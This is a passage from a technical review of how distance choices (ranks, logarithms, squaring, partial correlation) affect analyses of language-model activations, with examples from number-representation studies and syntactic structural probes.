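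*Power Weighted Shortest Paths for Clustering Euclidean Data* (2019) studies a family of such distances. Each is the p-th root of a sum, taken along the path, of edge lengths raised to the power p. For points in ordinary space with an edge between every pair, the direct edge is always a shortest path when p = 1, by the triangle inequality. Higher powers penalise long edges more, and in the limit only the longest edge on a path counts. Raising the edges to a power can change the ranks, but the final root cannot, because it is a strictly increasing function of the finished distance.

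*Superdiffusion on complex networks* (2018) applies an exponent to edge weights that measure connection strength. With an exponent of 0, the strengths have no effect, so the shortest path is the one with the fewest edges. Exponents between 0 and 1 favour paths with few edges and weak connections over paths with more edges and strong connections.

If every edge in a graph has length 1, transforming the edge lengths usually leaves the rank correlation unchanged. Any transform that gives each edge the same positive length multiplies every path length by the same constant, so the ranks stay the same. The logarithm is an exception, because log 1 = 0 and every path then has length 0.

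### Controlling for another hypothesis

Researchers often want to know whether a hypothesis explains anything beyond a simpler one, for instance whether parse-tree distance predicts activation distances after controlling for word order. A common tool for this is the partial Spearman correlation. *Compositionality in the semantic network*, a brain-imaging study of how people combine word meanings, uses it to control for several baseline models at once.

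To compute the partial correlation, the researcher first ranks every list, including the control lists. The researcher then fits two linear regressions, one predicting the hypothesis's ranks from the control ranks and the other predicting the activation distances' ranks from them. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts the regressions leave unexplained. Because ranking comes first, strictly increasing transforms of the finished lists leave the partial correlation unchanged.

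The order of the steps matters here too. If the regressions come before the ranking, squaring a control list can change the residuals and their ranks. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a study of gene-editing experiments, reports that some scripts in an earlier version ran the regressions on the raw values and then ranked the residuals. The two orders are not equivalent when the relation to the control variable is curved, as it was in that study, and the current version ranks the values before running the regressions.

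Regression on ranks still assumes that the ranks are linearly related. Suppose nine pairs of states have two component distances that take every combination of 0, 1 and 3, and each activation distance is exactly the sum of the two. A regression on the raw components explains all the variance in the activation distances. After ranking all three lists, the same regression explains only 96.3%. The other 3.7% is lost because the rank of a sum is not generally a weighted sum of the ranks. A third hypothesis that resembles this remainder could appear to explain some of the variance, even though the activation distances depend only on the first two. The same problem can arise in any regression of ranked activation distances on several ranked hypotheses.

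The choice of adjustment can change an estimate considerably. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 38 language models in 703 pairs to test whether models whose responses are organised differently share fewer wrong answers. More capable models might differ in both respects, so the study controls for capability. The estimated association is −0.026 with a linear control on the raw values, −0.110 with a quadratic control and −0.143 with a control on ranks. The quadratic and rank estimates are close, which suggests a curved relation to capability that the raw linear control misses. The paper therefore favours ranks, but notes that they can leave some confounding when the influences are additive on the raw scale, as in the nine-pair example.

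*Probability-Scale Residuals in HIV/AIDS Research* (2018) offers an alternative to linear regression on ranks. The researcher fits a model that predicts the whole distribution of each variable from the controls. The residual for an observation is the predicted probability of a smaller value minus the predicted probability of a larger one, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two variables' residuals. With no controls, it equals Spearman's rho. Unlike the traditional partial Spearman correlation, it estimates a well-defined population quantity if the fitted models are right.

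## Log of a distance or distance between logs: the case of numbers in language models

"Log distance" can mean two things for a pair of numbers x and y. It can mean log|x − y|, the logarithm of the distance between them. It can also mean |log x − log y|, which involves taking the logarithm of each number (a coordinate transform) and then measuring the distance between the results.

With natural logarithms, two pairs of numbers come out like this:

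| Pair | Difference | Log of the difference | Difference of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Taking the log of the difference leaves 10 and 14 further apart than 1 and 3. Taking the difference of the logs puts 1 and 3 further apart, because it equals the log of the ratio between the two numbers, and 3 is three times 1 while 14 is only 1.4 times 10. A rank correlation therefore gives log|x − y| the same score as the plain difference, but can give |log x − log y| a different one.

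The chain example becomes a test of this kind if its four items are the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Their base-2 logs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the differences between the logs equal the chain's distances: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The plain differences are 1, 2 and 4 between neighbours, 3 and 6 at two steps, and 7 at three. The difference of the logs has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the activation distances from the chain example. The plain difference and its logarithm both have a correlation of 0.77.

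Some comparisons between pairs cannot help with this test. If one pair lies inside another on the number line, as 3 and 5 lie inside 2 and 9, the inner pair is closer on every increasing scale. The choice of scale can change which pair is closer only if neither pair contains the other. The range of numbers also matters. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used the numbers 1 to 9 and found that cosine similarity fit both the difference between two numbers and their ratio almost perfectly. Over the 36 pairs of those numbers, the plain difference and the difference of the logs have a Pearson correlation of 0.85. The correlation is only 0.60 over the pairs of Cacioli's 26 numbers, which run up to 1,000, so his set separates the two hypotheses better.

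### Even or logarithmic spacing

Cacioli's study, from March 2026, takes its hypothesis from psychology. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is proportional to the size of the stimuli. One explanation is that the mind spaces magnitudes logarithmically, so that equal ratios are equally far apart. Cacioli tested whether language models do the same, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For Llama's best-fitting layers and cosine distance, the results were:

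| Hypothesised distance | Spearman correlation | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of the logs | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Plain difference | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.14 to 0.32 |

The Spearman correlations are the stronger evidence for a logarithmic coordinate. A low R² for the plain difference could mean only that activation distance rises along a curve, in which case a log or square root of the difference would fit better. But no increasing function of the difference can raise its Spearman correlation above 0.69.

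The low R² values for the plain differences, 0.14 to 0.32, are also close to what logarithmic spacing would produce. Because the two hypotheses correlate at 0.60, a straight-line fit to the plain differences would have an R² of about 0.35 even if activation distances were exactly proportional to the differences of the logs. The observed values are therefore not evidence that the model also spaces numbers evenly.

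The difference of the logs fit better than the plain difference in all 16 layers of the upper half of both models, with both cosine and Euclidean distance. The same was true in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, although the fit was weaker. Outside the final layer, its Spearman correlation reached 0.79 and its R² reached 0.54. The version of Llama without instruction tuning had a Spearman correlation of 0.95, so the spacing comes from pretraining.

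Cacioli cautions that any smooth compression of the numbers would give similar correlations. That is true of compressions close to the logarithm, as is the power function fitted to the data, but less true of milder ones such as the square root. The square roots of 16 and 30 are further apart than those of 1 and 4 (1.48 against 1), while the logarithms of 16 and 30 are closer together than those of 1 and 4 (0.63 against 1.39). A rank correlation can detect such reversals, but not whether activation distance is proportional to the difference between the logs.

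The straight-line fits do not settle that question either. Cacioli fitted lines to both cosine and Euclidean distances, but the two lines cannot both be exact, because cosine distance behaves like squared Euclidean distance when the vectors have similar lengths. The resulting curve would be hard to see. If a model placed many numbers evenly on a log scale, and its cosine distances were exactly proportional to the differences of the logs, a straight line would still explain 95% of the variance in its Euclidean distances. The best R² was 0.88, so other departures from the line are larger than this one. The agreement between the two metrics supports logarithmic over even spacing, but it does not show which of the two distances is proportional to the difference of the logs.

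### A fixed boost at digit boundaries

The numbers 9 and 10 are close in value but differ in length when written down. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether models put extra distance between numbers with different digit counts. The study compares two hypotheses by Spearman correlation. One is the difference of the logs. The other adds a fixed 1.0 to that difference whenever the two numbers fall on opposite sides of a boundary:

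d = |log x − log y| + 1.0 × (1 if the pair crosses the boundary, otherwise 0)

The experiment covered six models from five families. The table gives the lowest and highest gains in Spearman's rho from adding the boost, after averaging each model's gain over its middle and later layers.

| Boundary tested | Items | Gain in rho |
|---|---|---|
| One to two digits, at 10 | 4 to 20 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
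| Two to three digits, at 100 | 70 to 130 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| Control at 15 | 11 to 19 | Negative in all six models |
| Control at 150 | 130 to 170 | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| Hot or cold, at about 22 °C | −20 to 100 °C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Arbitrary boundary among invented words | 17 words in a stated order | 0.004 to 0.017 |

The controls are strong evidence that the extra distance is specific to digit boundaries. A boost in an arbitrary place, or at a boundary that exists only in meaning, made the fit worse or barely improved it. The effect also doesn't depend on the number of tokens, the units into which a model splits its text. Llama's fit improved at both boundaries even though 9, 10, 99 and 100 are each a single token in that model.

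The effect of the boost, however, depends on the base of the logarithm. Without the boost, changing the base only rescales the distances |log x − log y|. Once the formula adds a fixed 1.0, changing the base also changes the weight of the boost relative to the logs, which can alter the ranks. Adding 1 to the logarithm of a ratio is equivalent to multiplying the ratio by the base. The pair 9 and 10 has a ratio of 1.11, which the boost raises to 2.22 in base 2, 3.02 with natural logs and 11.1 in base 10.

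Cacioli writes "log" without stating the base. For the numbers 4 to 20, the base hardly matters. The largest ratio between two numbers on the same side of the boundary is 2.25, for 4 and 9. With natural or base-10 logs, every pair that crosses the boundary therefore ranks as further apart than every pair that does not, and the two bases give identical ranks. Base 2 swaps one pair of distances, putting 9 and 10 closer together than 4 and 9. Around 100, the ratios are so small that all three bases give the same ranks. Over a wider range, the base would matter. For example, 20 and 90 have a ratio of 4.5, so they would be further apart than 9 and 10 with natural logs but closer together with base-10 logs.

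This also shows how extreme the tested hypothesis is. With natural logs, it predicts that 9 and 10 are further apart than 10 and 20, and a boost of 100 would predict the same order as a boost of 1. A smaller boost might fit better. The study's regression analysis avoids the problem by estimating the size of the boost from the data, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. In that analysis, crossing the boundary at 10 explained another 5 to 27% of the variance in activation distance, depending on the model.

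The gains at 100 were 3.9 to 12.7 times those at 10, which Cacioli attributes to a larger change in format. The choice of numbers may explain part of the difference. The natural logs span only 0.62 from 70 to 130, compared with 1.61 from 4 to 20, so a jump of the same size would account for more of the variation in distance around 100.

### Numbers as strings

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, studied the written form of numbers more directly. They asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used linear regression to predict the ratings from a "Log-Linear" distance between the values and the Levenshtein distance between the strings. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions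 that turns one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart.

Together, the two distances gave a mean R² of 0.726 across the models. The numerical distance alone gave about 0.61 and the string distance alone about 0.21. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the Log-Linear distance with the plain difference |x − y|, the combined R² fell to 0.567.

It would be natural to credit this drop to the logarithm, but the replacement changed two things at once. Apart from a tiny constant that the authors add to each number so that 0 has a logarithm, their distance is

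1 − exp(−|log x − log y|) = 1 − smaller/larger = |x − y| / larger

This is a coordinate transform followed by exponential decay with a length scale of 1. The decay flattens large distances. The difference of the logs is 2.3 between 10 and 100 and twice that between 10 and 1,000, but the Log-Linear distances are 0.90 and 0.99. R² depends on both the flattening and the change of coordinate, so its drop from 0.726 to 0.567 does not isolate the effect of either.

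Two more regressions, one using |log x − log y| without decay and the other using an exponentially decayed |x − y|, would separate the effect of the logarithm from that of the decay. Spearman correlations between the ratings and each numerical distance alone would also isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the decay doesn't change the order of the ratios.

The decay makes a practical difference for distances from zero. The added constant is 0.0001, so without the decay the distance from 0 to 1 would be 9.2, larger than the 6.9 from 1 to 999. With the decay, both distances are almost exactly 1.

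The balance between value and string also depended on the prompt. When the prompt wrote each number as int(...), a programmer's notation for a whole number, the numerical distance alone explained about 65% of the variance in the models' ratings and the string distance 16%. With str(...), which marks a string of characters, the figures were 41% and 31%. Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe, which is a linear regression on the activations, to predict the Log-Linear distance. Its predictions correlated at 0.917 with that distance and at 0.393 with the string distance, although the two distances correlate with each other at only 0.266. A researcher who tests only numerical hypotheses on activations would miss the string component.

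### Linear probes and digit codes

The probes in Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) predict log₂ x, not x, in every experiment. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because their numbers have between 2 and 10 digits. "Linearly" in their title means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the logarithm, not that the model spaces numbers evenly. Cacioli presents Zhu and colleagues' work as reaching the opposite conclusion to the logarithmic result, but the two studies do not conflict on this point.

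A probe also finds only one direction in the activation space, whereas the distance between two activation vectors depends on every direction. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of direction can matter. They projected the activations for numbers near powers of ten onto a line and estimated the factor by which the gaps grow from one power to the next. The factor would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically.

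The factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models when they chose the line by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. It ranged from 1.15 to 14.87 when they used partial least squares, which finds a direction that varies together with the raw numbers. For Mistral-7B, the factor was 1.05 with principal component analysis and 14.87 with partial least squares, though the second estimate was very uncertain. Partial least squares favours directions in which the raw values are spread out, so it is more likely to find even spacing if any direction has it.

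*NumerosityVLM* (2026) fitted logarithmic and linear spacing to the numbers 1 to 100 in the language components of models that also process images. In the stronger models, a logarithmic curve had a mean R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. The only exception was the image-and-text model CLIP, where the line fit better (0.37, compared with 0.17 for the curve), though neither fit well.

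Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a more serious alternative without a number line, in which models store each digit separately at one of ten positions around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. Their probes recovered every digit of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

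Levy and Geva also changed Llama's activations to move one digit to the opposite side of its circle, for example to turn 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half. The digit code therefore affects the output, though they accept that the model may also encode the same number in other ways.

The digit code predicts distances that no increasing scale can reproduce. On the circle for the hundreds digit, 3 and 8 are opposite each other, while 3 and 9 are only four steps apart. If only this code mattered, 300 would be closer to 900 than to 800. On any number line, whether evenly or logarithmically spaced, 300 is closer to 800 because 800 lies between 300 and 900. Comparing nested pairs like these can therefore help detect digit codes, although it cannot distinguish logarithmic from even spacing.

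Cacioli's Weber's-law study controls for the number of digits, but not for which digits they are. Log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in activation distances and digit count for 8 to 15%. Since 300, 800 and 900 have the same number of digits, this control cannot detect a circular code. Cacioli also planned to look for periodic patterns in the residuals, but only if the main hypotheses explained less than 20% of the variance in most layers. This condition was never met, so the analysis was not run. A weaker periodic component could still be present despite a good logarithmic fit.

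The evidence that numbers lie neatly along a logarithmic line also comes mostly from uniform sentences. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict log₂ of a number from Mistral-7B's activations. The R² was above 0.998 for numbers in a fixed prompt, but 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from ordinary web text, grouped them by power of ten and averaged the activations in each group. In three models, it took four or five dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in these averages, which showed no clear progression from small to large. A hypothesis that fits 26 numbers in five carrier sentences may fit the same numbers much less well in running text.

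### Whether the model uses the spacing

A high correlation shows how a model arranges numbers, but not whether it uses that arrangement to compare them. To test this, Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then shifted the activations along the probe's direction while the model decided which of two quantities was larger. He measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed and compared this with the effect of shifts of the same size in random directions.

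In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic fit is modest, the probe's direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one. In layer 23, where the fit is best, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Mistral's ratios differed less, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in its best-fitting one. The effects were small even in Llama's layer 5, where the probability moved by 2.8 percentage points on average. The probe's direction is also only one of many candidates, because 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions allow a perfect fit in every layer. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that the comparison happens in the best-fitting layer, but it doesn't show that late layers make no use of magnitude.

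Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie along a curve, but replacing only their component along a single direction in layer 13 often changed the model's answer. An attention head in the next layer copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Later units compare them within the plane that these directions span.

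Distances between whole activation vectors include curvature that is irrelevant to comparing numbers, so the spacing of numbers along the direction the model uses to compare them may differ from their spacing in the whole vectors. To test a claim about how a model compares numbers, a researcher can compute activation distances along that direction alone and check whether they follow the plain difference between the numbers or the difference between their logs.

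## Squared or unsquared: what geometry each choice asserts

A network can lay out a chain of four states in many ways. For example, every step can continue in the same direction, or each step can be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

| State | Straight line | Perpendicular steps |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| s1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| s2 | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| s3 | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

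If the chain of states lies on a straight line with steps of length 1, the Euclidean distance D between two states equals the number of steps d between them. If the steps are perpendicular to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives D² = d, so states two steps apart are 1.41 units apart and the ends of the chain, three steps apart, are 1.73 units apart. The exponent is therefore a hypothesis about the directions of the steps, and squaring the hypothesised distances tests a different geometry from squaring the distances measured between activations.

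| Lists compared | Layout that makes them proportional |
|---|---|
| d with D, or d² with D² | Straight line |
| √d with D, or d with D² | Perpendicular steps |
| d² with D | None |

No layout makes D proportional to d². States two steps apart would have to be four times as far apart as neighbours, which is impossible because the route through the middle state is only twice the distance between neighbours. Pearson correlation allows an added constant, so d² can still score well on a short chain. But squaring the hypothesised distances makes geometric sense only if the researcher also squares the activation distances.

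The activation distances in the chain example, 1, 1.7 and 1.95, fall between those of the two layouts, and the angle between one step and the next is about 64 degrees. The Pearson correlation is 0.968 for d with D, 0.984 for √d with D and 0.981 for d with D².

### Why trees need an exponent of at least 2

A chain allows both layouts, but a tree with branches rules out unsquared distances. In the parse tree of "The old dog barked", "dog" is one edge from each of the other three words, which are two edges from one another. Suppose the activation distances equalled these numbers. "Barked" and "The" would each be 1 from "dog" and 2 from each other, so "dog" would lie exactly halfway between them. It would also lie halfway between "barked" and "old", for the same reason. "The" and "old" would then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

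Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, use this argument to show that chains are the only trees with an exact unsquared layout. They call a layout with Dᵖ = d a power-p embedding, and one with p = 2 a Pythagorean embedding.

Every tree has a Pythagorean embedding. We can build one by placing the root at the origin, giving each edge a direction perpendicular to all the others, and placing each node one unit from its parent in the direction of the edge that joins them. A path of m edges consists of m perpendicular unit steps, so the squared distance between its ends is m. For the example sentence, this can put "dog" at (0, 0, 0) and the other three words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

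No exponent below 2 works for every tree. Take a star with k outer nodes, each one edge from the centre, and put the centre at the origin. The outer nodes are then unit vectors v₁ to vₖ. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

0 ≤ |v₁ + … + vₖ|² = k + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum on the right has k(k − 1) terms, so their average is at least −1/(k − 1), and at least one pair has a dot product that high. For that pair,

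|vᵢ − vⱼ|² = 2 − 2(vᵢ · vⱼ) ≤ 2 + 2/(k − 1)

Any two outer nodes are two edges apart, so a power-p embedding needs |vᵢ − vⱼ|ᵖ = 2, which means a squared distance of 2^(2/p). For any p below 2, this is more than 2, but the upper limit on the squared distance falls towards 2 as the star grows, so a large enough star has no power-p embedding. The embedding first fails at three outer nodes for p = 1, five for p = 1.5 and 28 for p = 1.9.

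Coenen and colleagues cite a result by Isaac Schoenberg showing that exponents above 2 also work for every tree, though they know of no simple description of the layouts. So although 2 is the smallest exponent that works for every tree, a network is not mathematically required to use it.

*Phylogenetic Trees and Euclidean Embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) extends the construction to evolutionary trees, whose edges differ in length. Each edge becomes a step perpendicular to all the others, and the step's length is the square root of the edge's length. The layout is unique apart from rotation, reflection and shifting. Paths that share no edge are perpendicular, and no three nodes form an obtuse angle. A researcher can check these angles directly in a network.

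The steps need not be exactly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues also consider a layout in which each edge gets an independent random direction. In a space with many dimensions, such directions are nearly perpendicular. With 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between two nodes has a standard deviation of about 4% of the tree distance. Perpendicular steps are therefore a natural default in a large network, because each direction can be chosen independently, whereas a straight line requires every step to reuse the same direction.

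### How the structural probe came to use squares

Researchers were already using squared distances for parse trees before they had this explanation. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether two early language models, BERT and ELMo, encode whole parse trees. Their structural probe is a matrix B that transforms each word's activation vector h. Training adjusts B to minimise the average, over pairs of words in parsed sentences, of

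|d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

They squared the activation distance because this "consistently performs better", and left the reason open. One possibility they raised was that the exponent changes the gradients used in training.

Hewitt and Manning scored the trained probe by the Spearman correlation between its distances and the tree distances. They also computed a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and counted how many edges of the real parse tree it contained. For layer 16 of the larger BERT model, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 and the probe recovered 81.7% of the edges. A baseline that joins each word to the next scored 0.58 and 48.9%.

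Neither score depends on the exponent. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances. As Hewitt and Manning point out, taking the square root of every distance from a trained probe would leave both scores unchanged.

Squaring could still improve the scores because it changes the training. The training loss compares the values of the distances, so training with squared and unsquared distances leads to different matrices, which can rank the pairs of words differently. A higher score for the squared version therefore shows that training with squared distances produced a better matrix. It is only indirect evidence that the squared distances are proportional to tree distance.

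"The old dog barked" shows how the two losses differ. The squared loss can reach zero if the network lays out the sentence with perpendicular steps, but the unsquared loss can't with any matrix, because no layout matches the distances exactly. One compromise puts the three outer words at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2, and "dog" in the centre, 1.15 from each corner instead of 1. Both scores are still perfect for this sentence, because 1.15 is less than 2. But a single matrix has to serve every sentence, and compromises in larger trees can change the order of the distances.

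*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a follow-up study, also squares the distance because doing so gives better results, and notes that the theoretical motivation came later.

Even after this training, the fit to the ideal layout is rough. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of an edge in BERT's transformed space for each grammatical relation. In the ideal layout every average would be 1, but the measured averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5.

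*Deep Squared Euclidean Approximation to the Levenshtein Distance for DNA Storage* (2022) compares squared and unsquared distances outside language, training networks to place DNA sequences so that the distances between them approximate the number of edits separating them. Squared Euclidean distance again worked best, followed by the sum of absolute coordinate differences and then unsquared Euclidean distance. The paper's explanation resembles the random-direction layout. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of edits, while the other two distances do not.

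### Later probes

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) still uses squared distance but measures it in hyperbolic instead of Euclidean space. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with radius, which leaves more room for the branches of a tree. In layer 16 of the larger BERT model, the share of recovered edges rose from 81.7% to 85.9% and the Spearman correlation from 0.87 to 0.90. Rescaling the old distances could not have raised the Spearman correlation, so the hyperbolic probe must order some pairs differently. The gain may come from the geometry or from easier training, and Chen and colleagues do not conclude that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic.

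White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with one that levels off:

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

This raised the share of recovered edges in all six languages they tested, for example from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. It gave the best Spearman correlation in only two of the six, and in English the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly.

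The scores do not support that conclusion. For any fixed matrix B, the new distance is a strictly increasing function of the old one, so using the same matrix in Hewitt and Manning's linear probe would give the same order of distances, the same spanning tree and the same two scores. The new distance can only have helped by leading training to a different matrix. According to White and colleagues, this could happen because the gradient fades for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close words, which matter most for recovering edges.

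*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) keeps the squared distance and also uses direction. Its Polar Probe is trained to make edges with the same grammatical relation point the same way, and edges with different relations perpendicular. It recovers about as many edges as the structural probe and also identifies their relations.

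The two aims conflict when a relation repeats. In "the old brown dog", both adjectives have the same relation to "dog". If the steps from "dog" to each adjective have length 1 and the same direction, "old" and "brown" are at the same point, although they are two edges apart. A network can therefore meet both aims only approximately.

Recent work has largely kept the square. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) both use it. Vigneaux and colleagues tested five models and found that the probe recovers fewer edges between words that are further apart in the sentence. Their score counts edges, so taking square roots of the distances after training would not change it. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) applies the Polar Probe to graphs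 of entities and their relations, and its score also depends only on the order of the distances.

The exponent affects the results of *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) because the study enters the probe's squared distances into a regression. It reports that these distances differ between sentence types by about 5 to 20% of the baseline distance. Taking square roots would roughly halve the differences, to between 2.5 and 10%.

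Readers need to check both the definition of the distance and the training loss for an exponent. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024), for example, defines an unsquared distance and then squares it in the loss.

### Measured angles in concept hierarchies

Measuring the angles between steps tests the layout more directly than a probe's score. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, did this in vision and language models for hierarchies of concepts such as "mammal" and "dog". The step from a parent concept to its child was nearly perpendicular to the parent's own vector. But the steps from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of about −0.30, whereas a Pythagorean embedding requires 0. If both steps have length 1, a cosine of −0.30 makes the squared distance between the children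 2.6 instead of 2.

Averaging could explain part of this. Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the mean vector of its examples. If a parent's vector is close to the mean of its children's vectors, the steps from parent to children nearly cancel. With four children and steps of equal length, exact cancellation gives an average cosine of −0.33 between pairs of steps.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, suggest a deviation in the other direction. They trace the approximately perpendicular geometry of concepts to how often words occur near each other, which falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. If word vectors exactly followed the curve they fitted for a taxonomy of organisms, the steps from a parent to two of its children would have a cosine of +0.35, and the squared distance between the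 children would be only 1.29 times that between parent and child. Treating the steps in a concept hierarchy as perpendicular is therefore an approximation, and the error can be in either direction.

### Features, noise and cosine distance

Squared distances also suit hypotheses that involve no tree, because they add up across features that a network encodes in perpendicular directions. One example is the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two states differ. If each feature has a one-hot code, with a 1 in the coordinate for its value and a 0 in the coordinate for every other possible value, changing a feature changes two coordinates by 1 and adds 2 to the squared distance. A red square is then at a squared distance of 2 from a blue square and 4 from a blue circle, twice the Hamming distances of 1 and 2. The unsquared distances, 1.41 and 2, are not proportional to the Hamming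 distances.

Other counts of differences are also squared Euclidean distances. *Bayes estimators for phylogenetic reconstruction* (2009) shows this for several common distances between evolutionary trees, including one that counts the groupings found in only one of the two trees. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) shows it for path lengths in decision trees, and joins the coordinates from several trees into one longer vector so that their squared distances add.

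On a grid, the squared activation distance equals the Manhattan distance if every column step and every row step has its own perpendicular direction. If the network instead lays out the grid as a flat map, the unsquared activation distance equals the straight-line distance. These two hypothesised distances rank some pairs differently, so Spearman correlation can help to separate the layouts, which it cannot do on a chain. The difference is small, though, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of distances over the 300 pairs in a 5-by-5 grid.

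Measurement noise is another reason to square the activation distances. Equal noise adds the same constant c to every expected squared distance, which doesn't affect Pearson correlation. The expected D² is then d + c for a chain with perpendicular steps and d² + c for a straight line. The researcher can compare the squared activation distances with d to test for perpendicular steps and with d² to test for a line.

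Unequal noise is harder to handle. A state's average over 10 contexts has ten times the noise variance of an average over 100, if the contexts are independent and equally variable, so rare states look too far from everything else. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend cross-validated distances. For a language model, a researcher could split each state's contexts into two halves, compute the difference between two states in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. Noise that is independent between the halves then averages out, but the estimate is more variable. The result estimates a squared distance and can be negative, so it does not always have a real square root.

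Cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance when the activation vectors have equal lengths, so researchers who use it have already chosen a squared distance. Suppose a network places states 10 degrees apart along a circular arc centred on the origin. The cosine distances for one, two and three steps are 0.015, 0.060 and 0.134, close to the proportions 1, 4 and 9. Comparing them with the raw number of steps would test the wrong hypothesis for an ordered quantity on an arc.

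### Quantities along a line

Unsquared distances suit a quantity the network represents along a single direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models represent geographic location and time geometrically. If a model placed years evenly along a line, 1900 would be twice as far from 1920 as from 1910, but the squared distance would be four times as large. Squared distance would therefore not be proportional to the number of years between two dates.

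The same probe can therefore need different exponents for different hypotheses. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) applies its probes to parse trees, to a hierarchy of word meanings, which is also a tree, and to word positions in a sentence, which form a chain. If squared distance were proportional to the difference in position, each additional word would add a new perpendicular direction, whereas if unsquared distance were proportional to it, the model would have a single axis for position.

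Pearson correlation separates these possibilities only weakly. Over all pairs of states in a very long chain, the correlations are:

| Lists compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| d and √d | 0.975 |
| d and d² | 0.956 |
| √d and d² | 0.874 |

If a network uses exactly perpendicular steps, then D = √d, and a researcher who assumes a straight line still gets a correlation of 0.975. Noise makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. If the correct one scores 0.60 and the remaining variation is unrelated to d, the wrong one scores about 0.585. Short chains also make them harder to distinguish, since d and √d correlate at 0.997 over the six pairs of the four-state chain.

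Squaring the activation distances helps a little, because the competing hypotheses are then d and d², which correlate at 0.956. Squaring only the hypothesised distances does more harm, because a network with perfectly perpendicular steps then gets a correlation of only 0.874.

If a chain has 100 steps of length 1, its ends are 100 units apart when the steps form a straight line but only 10 units apart when they are all perpendicular to each other. The dot product of any two different steps is 1 in the straight layout and 0 in the perpendicular one, so comparing the directions of individual steps is a better test than comparing two high correlations. The two steps should have no state in common, because noise in a shared state's vector is added to one step and subtracted from the next, which makes consecutive steps appear to point in opposite directions.

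## Log compression and exponential decay: which pairs carry the result

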